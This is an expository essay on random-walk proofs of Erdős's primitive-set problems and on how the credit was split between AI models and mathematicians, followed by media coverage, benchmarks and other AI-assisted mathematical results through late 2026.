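It isn't enough to know that the first term is at most 1, because that leaves no room for the second. But the bound of 1 came from the inequality S(u) ≤ 1/u, where S(u) is the sum of Λ(q)/q^(1+u), and the same proof contained the stronger inequality S(u) ≤ log 2/(2ᵘ − 1). Expanding 1/(2ᵘ − 1) as 2⁻ᵘ + 2⁻²ᵘ + 2⁻³ᵘ + … and integrating as before gives, for p = 2ˣ,

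log p × Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(pq)) ≤ Σ x/(x + j)² ≤ x/(x + ½), with the middle sum over j ≥ 1.

The last step bounds a sum by an integral. The function x/(x + t)² is convex in t, so its value at t = j is at most its average between j − ½ and j + ½. The sum of its values over j ≥ 1 is therefore at most its integral from ½ to infinity, which is x/(x + ½).

This leaves room for 1/(2x + 1). Since k² is at least 4, the redirected mass is at most a quarter of 1/p + 1/p² + …, or 1/(4(p − 1)). That is less than 1/(2x + 1), because x is at most p − 1, which makes 2x + 1 at most 2p − 1, and 2p − 1 is less than 4(p − 1). For p = 2, the two terms are at most 0.645 and 0.164, or 0.809 together, so at least 19 percent of the mass that starts at 2 never moves up.

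It remains to check that the right mass passes through every number. Nothing arrives at a prime, because the walk never visits 1, so p has only its starting mass w(p). Now suppose that the right mass passes through every number smaller than some composite n. The mass that reaches n from a divisor d is

w(d) × (w(n)/w(d)) × P(n → d) = w(n) × P(n → d).

The downward probabilities from n add up to 1, so the total is w(n). For example, 12 receives 0.0148 from 4 and 0.0187 from 3 and 6 together, for a total of 0.0335, which is its weight. Without the redirected moves, 4 would receive only half its weight from 2, and the proof would fail.

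The new argument proves that the Erdős sum of any primitive set is at most 1.6366, which took Lichtman (2022) most of a 22-page paper. It treats all primes alike, with no separate case for 2, and does not depend on a narrow numerical margin. It also works for any list of primes. If all the prime factors of a primitive set's members are on the list, the set's Erdős sum is at most that of the listed primes.

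### The exceptional prime 2

For 2 to be Erdős-strong, no primitive set of even numbers can have an Erdős sum above 0.721, the value for 2 alone. Lichtman's best upper bound had been 0.80.

Alexeev and colleagues halve every member of the set and let the ordinary von Mangoldt chain act on the halves. For example, half of 24 is 12, from which the chain can move to 4, 6 or 3, so the walk on even numbers goes from 24 to 8, 12 or 6. It always ends at 2. To reverse it they need, for every n ≥ 1,

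Σ Λ(q)/(q log(nq) log(2nq)) ≤ 1/log(2n).

The left side can be written as the integral over u of S(u) × n⁻ᵘ × (1 − 2⁻ᵘ)/log 2. When we apply the bound S(u) ≤ log 2/(2ᵘ − 1), the factors of log 2 cancel, and (1 − 2⁻ᵘ)/(2ᵘ − 1) simplifies to 2⁻ᵘ. The left side is therefore at most the integral of (2n)⁻ᵘ, which is 1/log(2n).

The reversed walk starts with mass w(2) at 2 and carries mass exactly w(n) through every even number n. A primitive set of even numbers therefore has an Erdős sum of at most w(2), or 0.721.

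With some changes, the argument also shows that every odd prime is Erdős-strong. Adding up the results for all primes gives the direct proof of #164 that Lichtman and Pomerance had planned in 2018.

### The Banks–Martin conjecture for odd primes

The revised Banks–Martin conjecture concerns primitive sets whose members have at least k prime factors, all from a fixed list of odd primes. The conjecture is that, of these sets, the one consisting of all numbers with exactly k such prime factors has the largest Erdős sum.

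Here the walk should stop as soon as it reaches a number with exactly k prime factors. The von Mangoldt chain can miss these numbers. With k = 2, it might divide 45 = 3 × 3 × 5 by 9 and land on 5, which has only one prime factor. Alexeev and colleagues therefore allow the walk to divide by only one prime at a time. It divides n by p with a probability proportional to

v × p/(p − 2) × log p,

where v is the number of times p divides n. From 45 the walk moves to 15 with probability 0.71 and to 9 with probability 0.29. Without the factor p/(p − 2), these would be 0.58 and 0.42, so the factor makes the walk more likely to remove small primes.

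Instead of Barreto's invariant weight for the version without this factor, which is too small for some numbers, they keep the weight w(n) and show only that it is sub-invariant. The mass arriving at n comes from numbers np. Alexeev and colleagues split it into a part that depends on how often p already divides n and a part that does not. Let λ be the sum of v × p/(p − 2) × log p over the primes p that divide n. As fractions of w(n), the two parts are at most

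½ − log n/(2λ) and ½ + log n/(2λ),

which add up to exactly 1. The bound for the part that does not depend on repeated factors requires a further inequality about sums over odd primes, which they finish by computer with interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed error bounds.

The factor p/(p − 2) is undefined at p = 2. No other formula could fix this, because a walk that satisfied the same conditions with 2 included would imply the original conjecture, which Lichtman had shown to be false.

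The theorem implies that the Erdős sums of odd numbers with exactly k prime factors never rise as k grows, as Lichtman's computations had suggested. *Monotonicity of Erdős sums*, a November 2026 paper, also studies how these sums change with k. Its author thanks Lichtman for guidance and used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to develop and check proofs.

### Infinite divisibility chains

For #1217, suppose that the sum of 1/(a log a) over the members a of a set A up to x is about c log log x for arbitrarily large x, with c > 0. Alexeev and colleagues prove that A contains an infinite divisibility chain that, for infinitely many x, has at least about c log log x members up to x. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi had assumed more about the set and obtained shorter chains.

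The walk is the unmodified upward von Mangoldt chain, starting from 1. It visits each n with probability ν(n), which is close to 1/(n log n) for large n. For the values of x in question, its path therefore contains on average about c log log x members of A up to x. For each such x, some path must contain at least the average number.

The difficulty is to find one path that works for infinitely many x. The average could come from rare paths with enormous numbers of members of A, and these paths could differ for each x, while most paths contain few members. To rule this out, Alexeev and colleagues bound the average of the square of the count. A path that reaches n has visited at most as many smaller numbers as n has prime factors, since every step adds at least one prime factor. Numbers up to x have on average only about log log x prime factors, so paths with far more visits than that contribute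 little to the average. A standard theorem about limits of averages then gives a positive probability that a single path contains enough members of A for infinitely many x. This proves that the chain exists without identifying the numbers in it.

GPT's proof of #1217 used a variant of the random clocks that had also appeared in several of Arb Research's runs. In that variant, the walk no longer skips over primes, but the probability of visiting a number depends on its prime factors in a messier way. Tao adapted the argument to the clocks behind the von Mangoldt chain.

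### Who did what

Alexeev and colleagues state at the end of the paper that two of the initial proofs, those of #1196 and #1217, came from autonomous runs of GPT-5.4 Pro. The others came from people working with AI models.

| Result | Best earlier result | Walk in the paper | AI's part in the initial proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1196 | upper bound of 1.399 | von Mangoldt chain | autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro |
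| #1217 | about 0.56 of the conjectured length | upward von Mangoldt chain from 1 | autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro |
| #164 | Lichtman's proof of 2022 | changed at prime powers so that it stops at primes | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted |
| 2 is Erdős-strong | bound of 0.80 instead of 0.72 | von Mangoldt chain on the halves of even numbers | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |
| Banks–Martin for odd primes | k = 1 and some restricted lists | divides by one prime at a time | early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted |

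According to the paper, people contributed the downward chain for #164 and suggested the two inequalities that make the weight sub-invariant, the bound log 2/(2ᵘ − 1) and the bound x/(x + ½) that follows from it. Those are most of the ideas in the proof. Tao described a typical workflow in which a person suggests an inequality and an AI tool quickly tests it numerically or even proves it.

The authors also used ChatGPT to draw figures, search the literature, proofread and suggest further results. They kept five remarks that started as its suggestions and discarded several others. One of the five gives a version of #1196 for sets whose members share no prime factor with a fixed number. For large odd numbers, for instance, the bound is ½ instead of 1. The proof of #1196 needs almost no change, because a walk that starts at an odd number can land only on odd numbers, which receive about half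 of the mass.

The human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs, using the AI-generated ones as starting points where appropriate. Alexeev then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to produce Lean versions of both proofs of #164 and of the theorem about 2.

This account comes from the authors, one of whom works for OpenAI, and Barreto had said that he would soon join the company. Anyone can check the account of #1196 against Price's shared chat, but the account of the joint work is much harder to check, because "assisted" and "helped" could mean anything from a routine calculation to the main idea. Still, the authors credit people with the key steps in #164, which a company wanting to advertise its model might have preferred to leave out. GPT did not prove everything in the paper, but #1196 was not its only independent success.

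### Lichtman's intuition about the problems

In April Lichtman told Scientific American that the new method "is really confirming" his old intuition that these problems belonged together. The paper largely supports this, since its proofs all use the fact that a path along divisors meets a primitive set at most once, except for #1217, where the proof counts how often such a path meets a given set.

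Part of the connection was known before GPT's solution, as Lichtman had pointed out that the revised Banks–Martin conjecture would imply #1196. The paper explains why. Among very large numbers, those with fewer than k odd prime factors contribute almost nothing to an Erdős sum. The remaining members of a primitive set can be grouped by how many times 2 divides them. Removing the factors of 2 from each group leaves an odd primitive set, and by the conjecture its Erdős sum is at most that of the odd numbers with exactly k prime factors. Multiplying the members of a set by 2ʲ reduces its sum by at least a factor of 2ʲ, so the total is at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the sum for those odd numbers. Lichtman had proved in 2019 that this sum tends to ½, which gives the limit of 1.

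The link with #1217 is more surprising because nobody has found a way to derive #1217 from #1196, yet the same random walk proves both. Each application still needs its own choice of walk or weight. Tao described the changes to the von Mangoldt chain as "various small ad hoc modifications".

Applying the method to problems it did not come from is a stronger test. In *Erdős Problem #858*, Bloom credits Przemek Chojecki and GPT-5.4 Pro with a solution that Chojecki called "the cleanest application" of the ideas from #1196. The problem is to find how large the sum of 1/n can be over a set of whole numbers up to N in which a member a may divide another member only if the quotient has a prime factor no greater than a. For example, 3 and 6 can both belong to the set, but 2 and 6 cannot.

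Chojecki showed that the maximum is about 0.6188 × log N. In the flow version of the argument, all the flow from each number goes to a single smaller number. Outflow exceeds inflow at numbers above about N^0.28, and the reverse holds below that threshold. The best set consists essentially of the numbers above the threshold whose flow goes directly to a number below the threshold. Chojecki could not get this result from one prompt and described his first write-up as "a messy result of back-and-forth" with several instances of GPT-5.4 Pro.

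The method also extends beyond whole numbers. Sawin found versions of some of the results for polynomials over finite fields, and Gorodetsky did the same for permutations, ordered by deleting cycles. Both settings share the property of whole numbers that matters for the walk. The degrees of a polynomial's irreducible factors add up to its degree, and the lengths of a permutation's cycles add up to its size, just as the logarithms of the prime factors of n add up to log n.

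The method works less well for finding an exact constant. Behrend proved in 1935 that for a primitive set of numbers up to x, the sum of 1/n is at most some constant times log x/√(log log x). Rudolf Ahlswede, Levon Khachatrian and Sárközy extended this in 2004 to numbers between y/x and y, for any y ≥ x. Alexeev and colleagues reprove the extended bound with an upward walk that multiplies by random powers of primes up to x. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi proved in *On an extremal problem concerning primitive sequences* (1967) that the best constant in Behrend's original case is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The random walk does not give this constant, because the estimates for the starting mass and the visiting probabilities both contain unspecified constants. Erdős had earlier sketched a proof of the constant, but Ian Anderson showed that the sketch gave only 1/√π, about 40 percent too large.

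Problem #143 is a more serious gap, because Lichtman had worked on it himself. It concerns sets of real numbers in which no multiple of one member comes within 1 of another. For sets of whole numbers, this condition is the same as being primitive. Erdős asked whether the sum of 1/(x log x) over such a set must still be finite, and offered $500 for settling what he called "this annoying diophantine problem".

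The random walks fail here because approximate divisibility does not carry over from one step to the next. Twice 10 is 20, which is within 1 of 20.9, and five times 20.9 is 104.5, but no multiple of 10 is within 1 of 104.5. A path could go from 104.5 to 20.9 and then to 10, and so meet the permitted set {10, 104.5} twice. Koukoulopoulos, Lamzouri and Lichtman (2025), in *Erdős's integer dilation approximation problem and GCD graphs*, had proved a weaker statement, that the sum of 1/x over the members up to N grows more slowly than log N. Their proof used networks that link numbers with large common divisors. Alexeev and colleagues found no way to go further with the new method.

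## Lichtman's description of AI as a collaborator, May to December 2026

On 16 May 2026, twelve days after Tao announced the joint paper, the BBC released an episode of More or Less about #1196. The nine-minute programme leaves out nearly all the mathematics. The presenter, Charlotte McDonald, explains why 4, 5 and 6 form a primitive set, then tells listeners that everything else is "way too complicated". Near the end, Lichtman describes what AI has become for a working mathematician.

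Lichtman said that AI could now "provide intuitions like a trusted colleague could". He compared it to someone down the hall who comes up with crazy ideas, and thought the ideas would sometimes work out. He added that "right now in 2026" AI was at the stage of "a collaborator kind of feedback".

Lichtman's description is more modest than the word "collaborator" suggests. He dated it and conceded that much of the output leads to no results. He credited AI only with intuitions and feedback, although GPT-5.4 Pro had supplied a whole proof a month earlier.

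His other general remark was that "you just want to know something is true". He soon narrowed this, saying that "for certain problems" one only wants the answer, however it was obtained.

The programme also contains a much stronger claim, that "you're always going to need mathematicians" even if AI keeps getting better at solutions. This is almost certainly McDonald speaking, although the transcript runs the line straight on from Lichtman's remark about a trusted colleague without marking a change of speaker. The list of quotations published with the transcript attributes the line to her. In the same passage, the speaker also says that AI could only work because there are "people like Jared", which Lichtman would hardly say about himself. Software produced the transcript, and it contains errors, including in his name ("Jared Ducal Lictman"), but the reference to Jared in the third person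 is hard to explain as a transcription error.

A summary on the same page describes AI as a collaborative tool "rather than a replacement" for mathematicians, but Lichtman does not discuss replacement in the broadcast.

### The September articles

In early September BBC Mundo, the BBC's Spanish-language service, turned the programme into an article. The Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre published it on 6 September as *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* (2026), and the Argentine site MDZ Online carried it the next day under the same headline. The full headline describes a mathematician who had spent seven years on an enigma "solved by an amateur".

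The opening paragraphs in MDZ Online follow McDonald's script almost sentence by sentence, including her references to fiendish problems and mere humans. They credit AI with the solution, which contradicts the headline. In May, McDonald said that AI "appeared to solve" the problem, while the September article says that it did solve it. The firmer wording was justified, since a Lean version of the proof had existed since early May.

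The Chilean outlet BioBioChile instead credited AI, in the headline of *La IA resolvió en 80 minutos un antiguo problema matemático* (2026), with solving in 80 minutes what an expert could not solve in seven years, and did not mention the amateur.

Lichtman had also used the word "amateur" on the programme, but to describe someone who had run GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem. Price said that he had "used an AI from OpenAI" to solve it. In both accounts, the model did the mathematics. The headline about an amateur is misleading because it leaves this out and suggests that someone without training out-thought a specialist.

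On 30 September the story reached France in Linternaute's *Mathématiques* (2026), which cites the BBC and has a similar headline. Several details had changed by then:

| Subject | More or Less, May | Linternaute, September |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive sets | the topic of the problems under discussion | the topic of many of the 1,200 Erdős problems |
| #164 | Lichtman used it in his doctorate | the foundation of his thesis |
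| The idea of the proof | "very nice" | "excellent" |
| Origin of the method | not discussed | a neglected method that AI dug up in the literature |

The last change is the only serious one, because it denies that the method was new. Nothing Lichtman said in May supports that claim. The French writers may have misunderstood the correct statement that the ingredients of the proof were already well known.

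Accounts of the seven years are also inconsistent. Linternaute's headline mentions seven years, but according to its text, Lichtman solved #164 in four years and then worked on #1196 for another three. According to the programme, he had been thinking about #1196 "for all that time".

The French version smooths the remark about collaboration: AI is beginning to work "in a way, like a kind of collaborator" with whom one can exchange ideas and get comments. The broadcast does not mention exchanging ideas. A translator may have added this to make sense of a tangled spoken sentence, or BBC Mundo may have used more of the interview. The article omits that the ideas are fruitful only part of the time and that Lichtman was talking about a particular moment. By the end of September, after a summer in which AI had solved much more famous problems, readers were still getting his remark from the spring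 as his current opinion.

His view was not especially rare among mathematicians, although Linternaute also calls it "rare" these days. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), published on 13 April, the day of Price's run, puts the turning point in July 2025. That month, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone then began trying them out.

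### Does the word fit #1196?

GPT-5.4 Pro's work on 13 April went well beyond feedback. The email Lichtman received contained the idea of trying a different random walk, the right probabilities and an estimate of the total. If a colleague had suggested only the different walk in April, Lichtman would have had an intuition of the kind he described on the radio, and the two of them would still have had to work out the rest.

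Lichtman and the AI also did not exchange ideas, since he saw only the finished answer, which did not build on his own plan for the problem. This was more like receiving a correct proof in a stranger's letter than having a conversation down the hall.

His description fits the weeks after the email much better, because he and his co-authors were then trading suggestions with AI tools as they wrote the joint paper. He gave the interview around that time, so he may have had this work in mind at least as much as Price's run.

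McDonald's remark that AI could only work because of people like Lichtman is right about how the result gained acceptance, but it is harder to defend as a claim about how the model found the proof. Although the model had presumably learned from his papers, the central step of its proof was to abandon their approach, and nobody knows how much the proof depended on them.

Lichtman's tie to Math, Inc. is relevant here because the company sells AI tools to mathematicians and benefits if they think of AI as a collaborator. Tao has described the joint work in similar terms, but he also works with the company, so his agreement is not fully independent.

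### Four days later

Lichtman had been right to date his remark, because on 20 May, four days after the broadcast, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. Erdős believed that among n points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n (more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every fixed ε > 0). The model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model.

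The aftermath resembled that of #1196. People used related techniques to solve other important problems within days, and substantially improved the result within weeks. Will Sawin, who had helped find the exact weight for #1196, showed that ε can exceed 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America column *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*.

The columnist, who once wrote a paper with Erdős, thinks that the model worked with ideas mathematicians had already explored, and that its contribution was to assume Erdős was wrong and apply known approaches, with considerable effort, until one gave a counterexample. Quanta Magazine describes the proof as innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because ideas can be old in one field and new in another,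 as the von Mangoldt function was for primitive sets.

This supports Lichtman's description of AI as a colleague with crazy ideas better than #1196 does. If a mathematician spends a year trying to refute a conjecture that most experts believe, they will probably have nothing to show for it. A model can make the attempt with little effort, so a failure doesn't take up a year of anyone's time.

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about when one system of polynomial formulas can undo another. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten further advances by a model named Astra, including solutions to three more of Erdős's problems. According to Quanta Magazine, many mathematicians hailed these results as a phase transition in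 what AI can do in mathematics.

OpenAI also used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for over 50 years. The conjecture is that in any connected network that stays connected when any single link is removed, one can choose closed loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that all it took was telling the model not to give up. One successful run can't show that this encouragement made a difference, and the same is true of Price's request for creativity. But if the encouragement was the only human contribution, "collaborator" overstates the human's role.

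### How often the output bears fruit

Famous successes can't show how often AI's ideas work out. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao listed problems with this kind of evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not", the cost of the attempts is often secret, outsiders can't tell how much people guided the model, and part of the solution may already have been published.

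By these standards, #1196 is one of the better-documented cases, with a public chat and no known earlier proof. The documentation does not cover the failures on other open problems.

Tom Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom tried to supply that missing part in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, and Bloom runs erdosproblems.com. Bloom went through the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026 and picked the ones he found most interesting and that seemed most difficult. Each had to be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

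The resulting list has 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems, because one problem became three conjectures and another became two. For each conjecture, an AI system has to write a proof or a disproof in Lean. It gets one attempt, without human guidance, and can use at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can consult a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dating up to 2022.

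GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3 percent), and the four other systems that Adamczewski and Bloom tested solved none. The whole test costs at most $20,400 per system, so Astra's two solutions cost at most $10,200 each, including the failed attempts.

The list contains only problems that were still unsolved in August, after people had been trying AI models on the problems on Bloom's site for almost a year. It excludes every problem solved before then, including #1196. This is the most obvious of several reasons why the result doesn't mean that AI fails 97 percent of the time.

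The test also requires proofs in Lean, so the prose proof that Price received would have scored zero. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model may find a correct argument and then run out of budget while formalising it, especially if the argument relies on standard theorems not yet in Lean's library. They conclude that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

The benchmark also gives no credit for partial progress. A system that reduces a conjecture to another famous open problem scores zero, although a colleague who did the same would have been made a coauthor. The benchmark therefore measures whether AI can solve hard problems without mathematicians, whereas Lichtman was describing AI as a collaborator. In the late summer of 2026, at $300 a problem, AI almost never solved these problems on its own.

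Adamczewski and Bloom describe two other systematic attempts. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in Google DeepMind's Lean collection. The other, First Proof, used questions from mathematicians' own research, which the contributors had already solved with short proofs they had never published or posted online. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten such questions, and thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them.

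In October, OpenAI posted a much larger set of attempts, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model containing solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), an analysis of the release, the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Price had worked the same way in April.

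| Attempt | Problems | Successes | Form of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arb Research's repeat runs, April | #1196, ten times | 8 claimed proofs | quick reading by Tao |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 formal statements | 9 | Lean |
| First Proof, second round | 10 | 7 with at least one passing grade | expert referees |
| FrontierMath Erdős, best system | 68 | 2 | Lean |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | solutions or progress on 372 | Lean for about 45 percent of the papers |

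The rates range from under 3 percent to 80 percent, and most of the difference probably comes from the choice of problems. The repeat runs have the highest rate because Arb Research chose a problem that the model had already solved. OpenAI's 9 percent includes both full solutions and partial progress. The nine statements in the second row come from seven numbered problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of those problems.

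First Proof comes closest to Lichtman's situation of asking someone down the hall. A mathematician in the middle of a project usually needs a lemma with a short proof, and rarely needs the answer to a question that no one has solved since 1950. On lemma-sized questions, the four systems together already succeeded more often than "some part of the time" suggests. No single system did better than the four combined, and its user would still have had to work out which of its answers were right.

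Bloom had earlier criticised the use of his site as a measure of AI progress, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He now names the solutions to the unit distance problem and to problems #146 and #183 as the most notable exceptions, and says they mark "a watershed moment". He does not mention #1196. It had received far more expert attention than the obscure problems, mostly from Lichtman and the people he consulted, but it was never as famous as the unit distance problem.

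He and Adamczewski also caution that even a famously difficult problem "may fall to a small tweak of existing methods", and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work. This caution applies almost exactly to #1196.

### Wanting only the answer

Mathematicians sometimes mind when a colleague solves a problem before they do, particularly if they had nearly solved it themselves. This is a weak point in Lichtman's comparison with a colleague who solves a problem one cares about.

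Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was in that position in September. He was close to an important proof when OpenAI used its enormous resources to get there first, according to Diario de Yucatán's *El matemático que quedó atrapado entre OpenAI y Anthropic* (2026), a translation of a New York Times article. Over the Labor Day weekend he felt as if one of the AI companies had run him over. The problem, which concerned the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's solution took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, far more effort than Price's 80 minutes.

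According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Whoever is right, the case shows how much Lichtman's remark about wanting to know what is true depends on his circumstances, though it does not refute the remark. He had been stuck on #1196, had no unpublished solution to lose, and had not been racing an AI company with its own interest in the credit. Within weeks he was a co-author of the paper.

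Buckmaster was also working with AI. He could have fully agreed with what Lichtman said about collaborators and still have felt demoralized by someone else's AI collaborator.

Hugo Duminil-Copin, a probabilist in Geneva and at the IHES near Paris who won a Fields Medal in 2022, raises a different objection in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026). He asks whether mathematicians need, or should welcome, the rapid spread of AI-generated proofs in every area of the subject. He concedes that frontier models are "far better than I am in many mathematical tasks" and know his field encyclopedically, while he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs. He also thinks it would be absurd to deny that problems with urgent applications will benefit.

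Lichtman's phrase "for certain problems" allows for this. If an engineer needs to know whether an algorithm always works, any correct proof is enough. Nobody has a practical need to know the Erdős sum of a primitive set, and mathematicians value a proof of #1196 mainly for what they learn from it. By that standard, Price's run would have been much less valuable if it had produced a correct but incomprehensible calculation. Lichtman was happy in April partly because he saw at once that he could use the idea on other problems.

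AI can be a difficult collaborator when it produces more proofs than experts have time to read. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which leaves roughly 400 in prose alone. If each took an expert one hour to read, as #1196 first took Lichtman, reading them all would take ten working weeks. An hour is enough only if the proof is short and the reader knows the problem as well as Lichtman did.

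### Proofs that no one reads to the end

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, told Science Friday's *Could AI make mathematicians obsolete* that if an AI produces a proof beyond human understanding and writes it only in ordinary language, there is an argument that mathematicians should "throw it in the garbage" and ask for a formalised proof. Human experts wrote the programs that check formalised proofs, so she thinks people can trust those programs.

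The text Lichtman received would have been acceptable under this rule because he could understand it, however badly GPT had written it. But the rule would change his role. McDonald argued that mathematicians will always be necessary because the public can't make sense of mathematical output without them, whereas it can make sense of a photograph or a newspaper article on its own. The public can't make sense of a Lean proof either, but it doesn't need a mathematician to read the proof line by line to find out whether it is correct. Someone must still check that the theorem is stated properly and explain why it is true.

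The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November took this much further. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the primes are spread. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that on 20 November Alpöge posted four pages on his website announcing that he had proved it with Claude. He published the formal proof, an archive of 17 million lines of Lean, the same day. It is about 85 times as long as Math, Inc.'s two sphere-packing formalisations combined, and reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

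Alpöge's announcement was close to Lichtman's idea of AI as a collaborator. He wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", in a sentence that Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) quotes before mocking the whole episode. The press described the result similarly. The headline of Executive Digest's *Matemático anuncia resolução de problema célebre com ajuda da IA* (2026) describes a mathematician solving the problem "with the help of AI". Here the professional gets the credit and the model is his helper, while headlines about #1196 credited either an amateur or a machine. The labels match the person's status more closely than the division of labour. "Working with" could mean anything from a single prompt to months of joint effort, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude.

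In 2026, Lichtman described AI as "someone down the hall who is coming up with crazy ideas". By the end of the year, that description was too weak for problems like the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them before 2026. AI helped to solve two more within a year, and Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their own solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in November. In an essay she calls an existential crisis, Christina Pagel asks whether machines, which have been better than people at sums for decades, are now better at pure mathematical reasoning too.

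His other remark has held up better. Lichtman's 2018 work on Erdős-strong primes relied partly on the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists can now use the hypothesis as a theorem without first reading 17 million lines or settling how much of the proof was Claude's.
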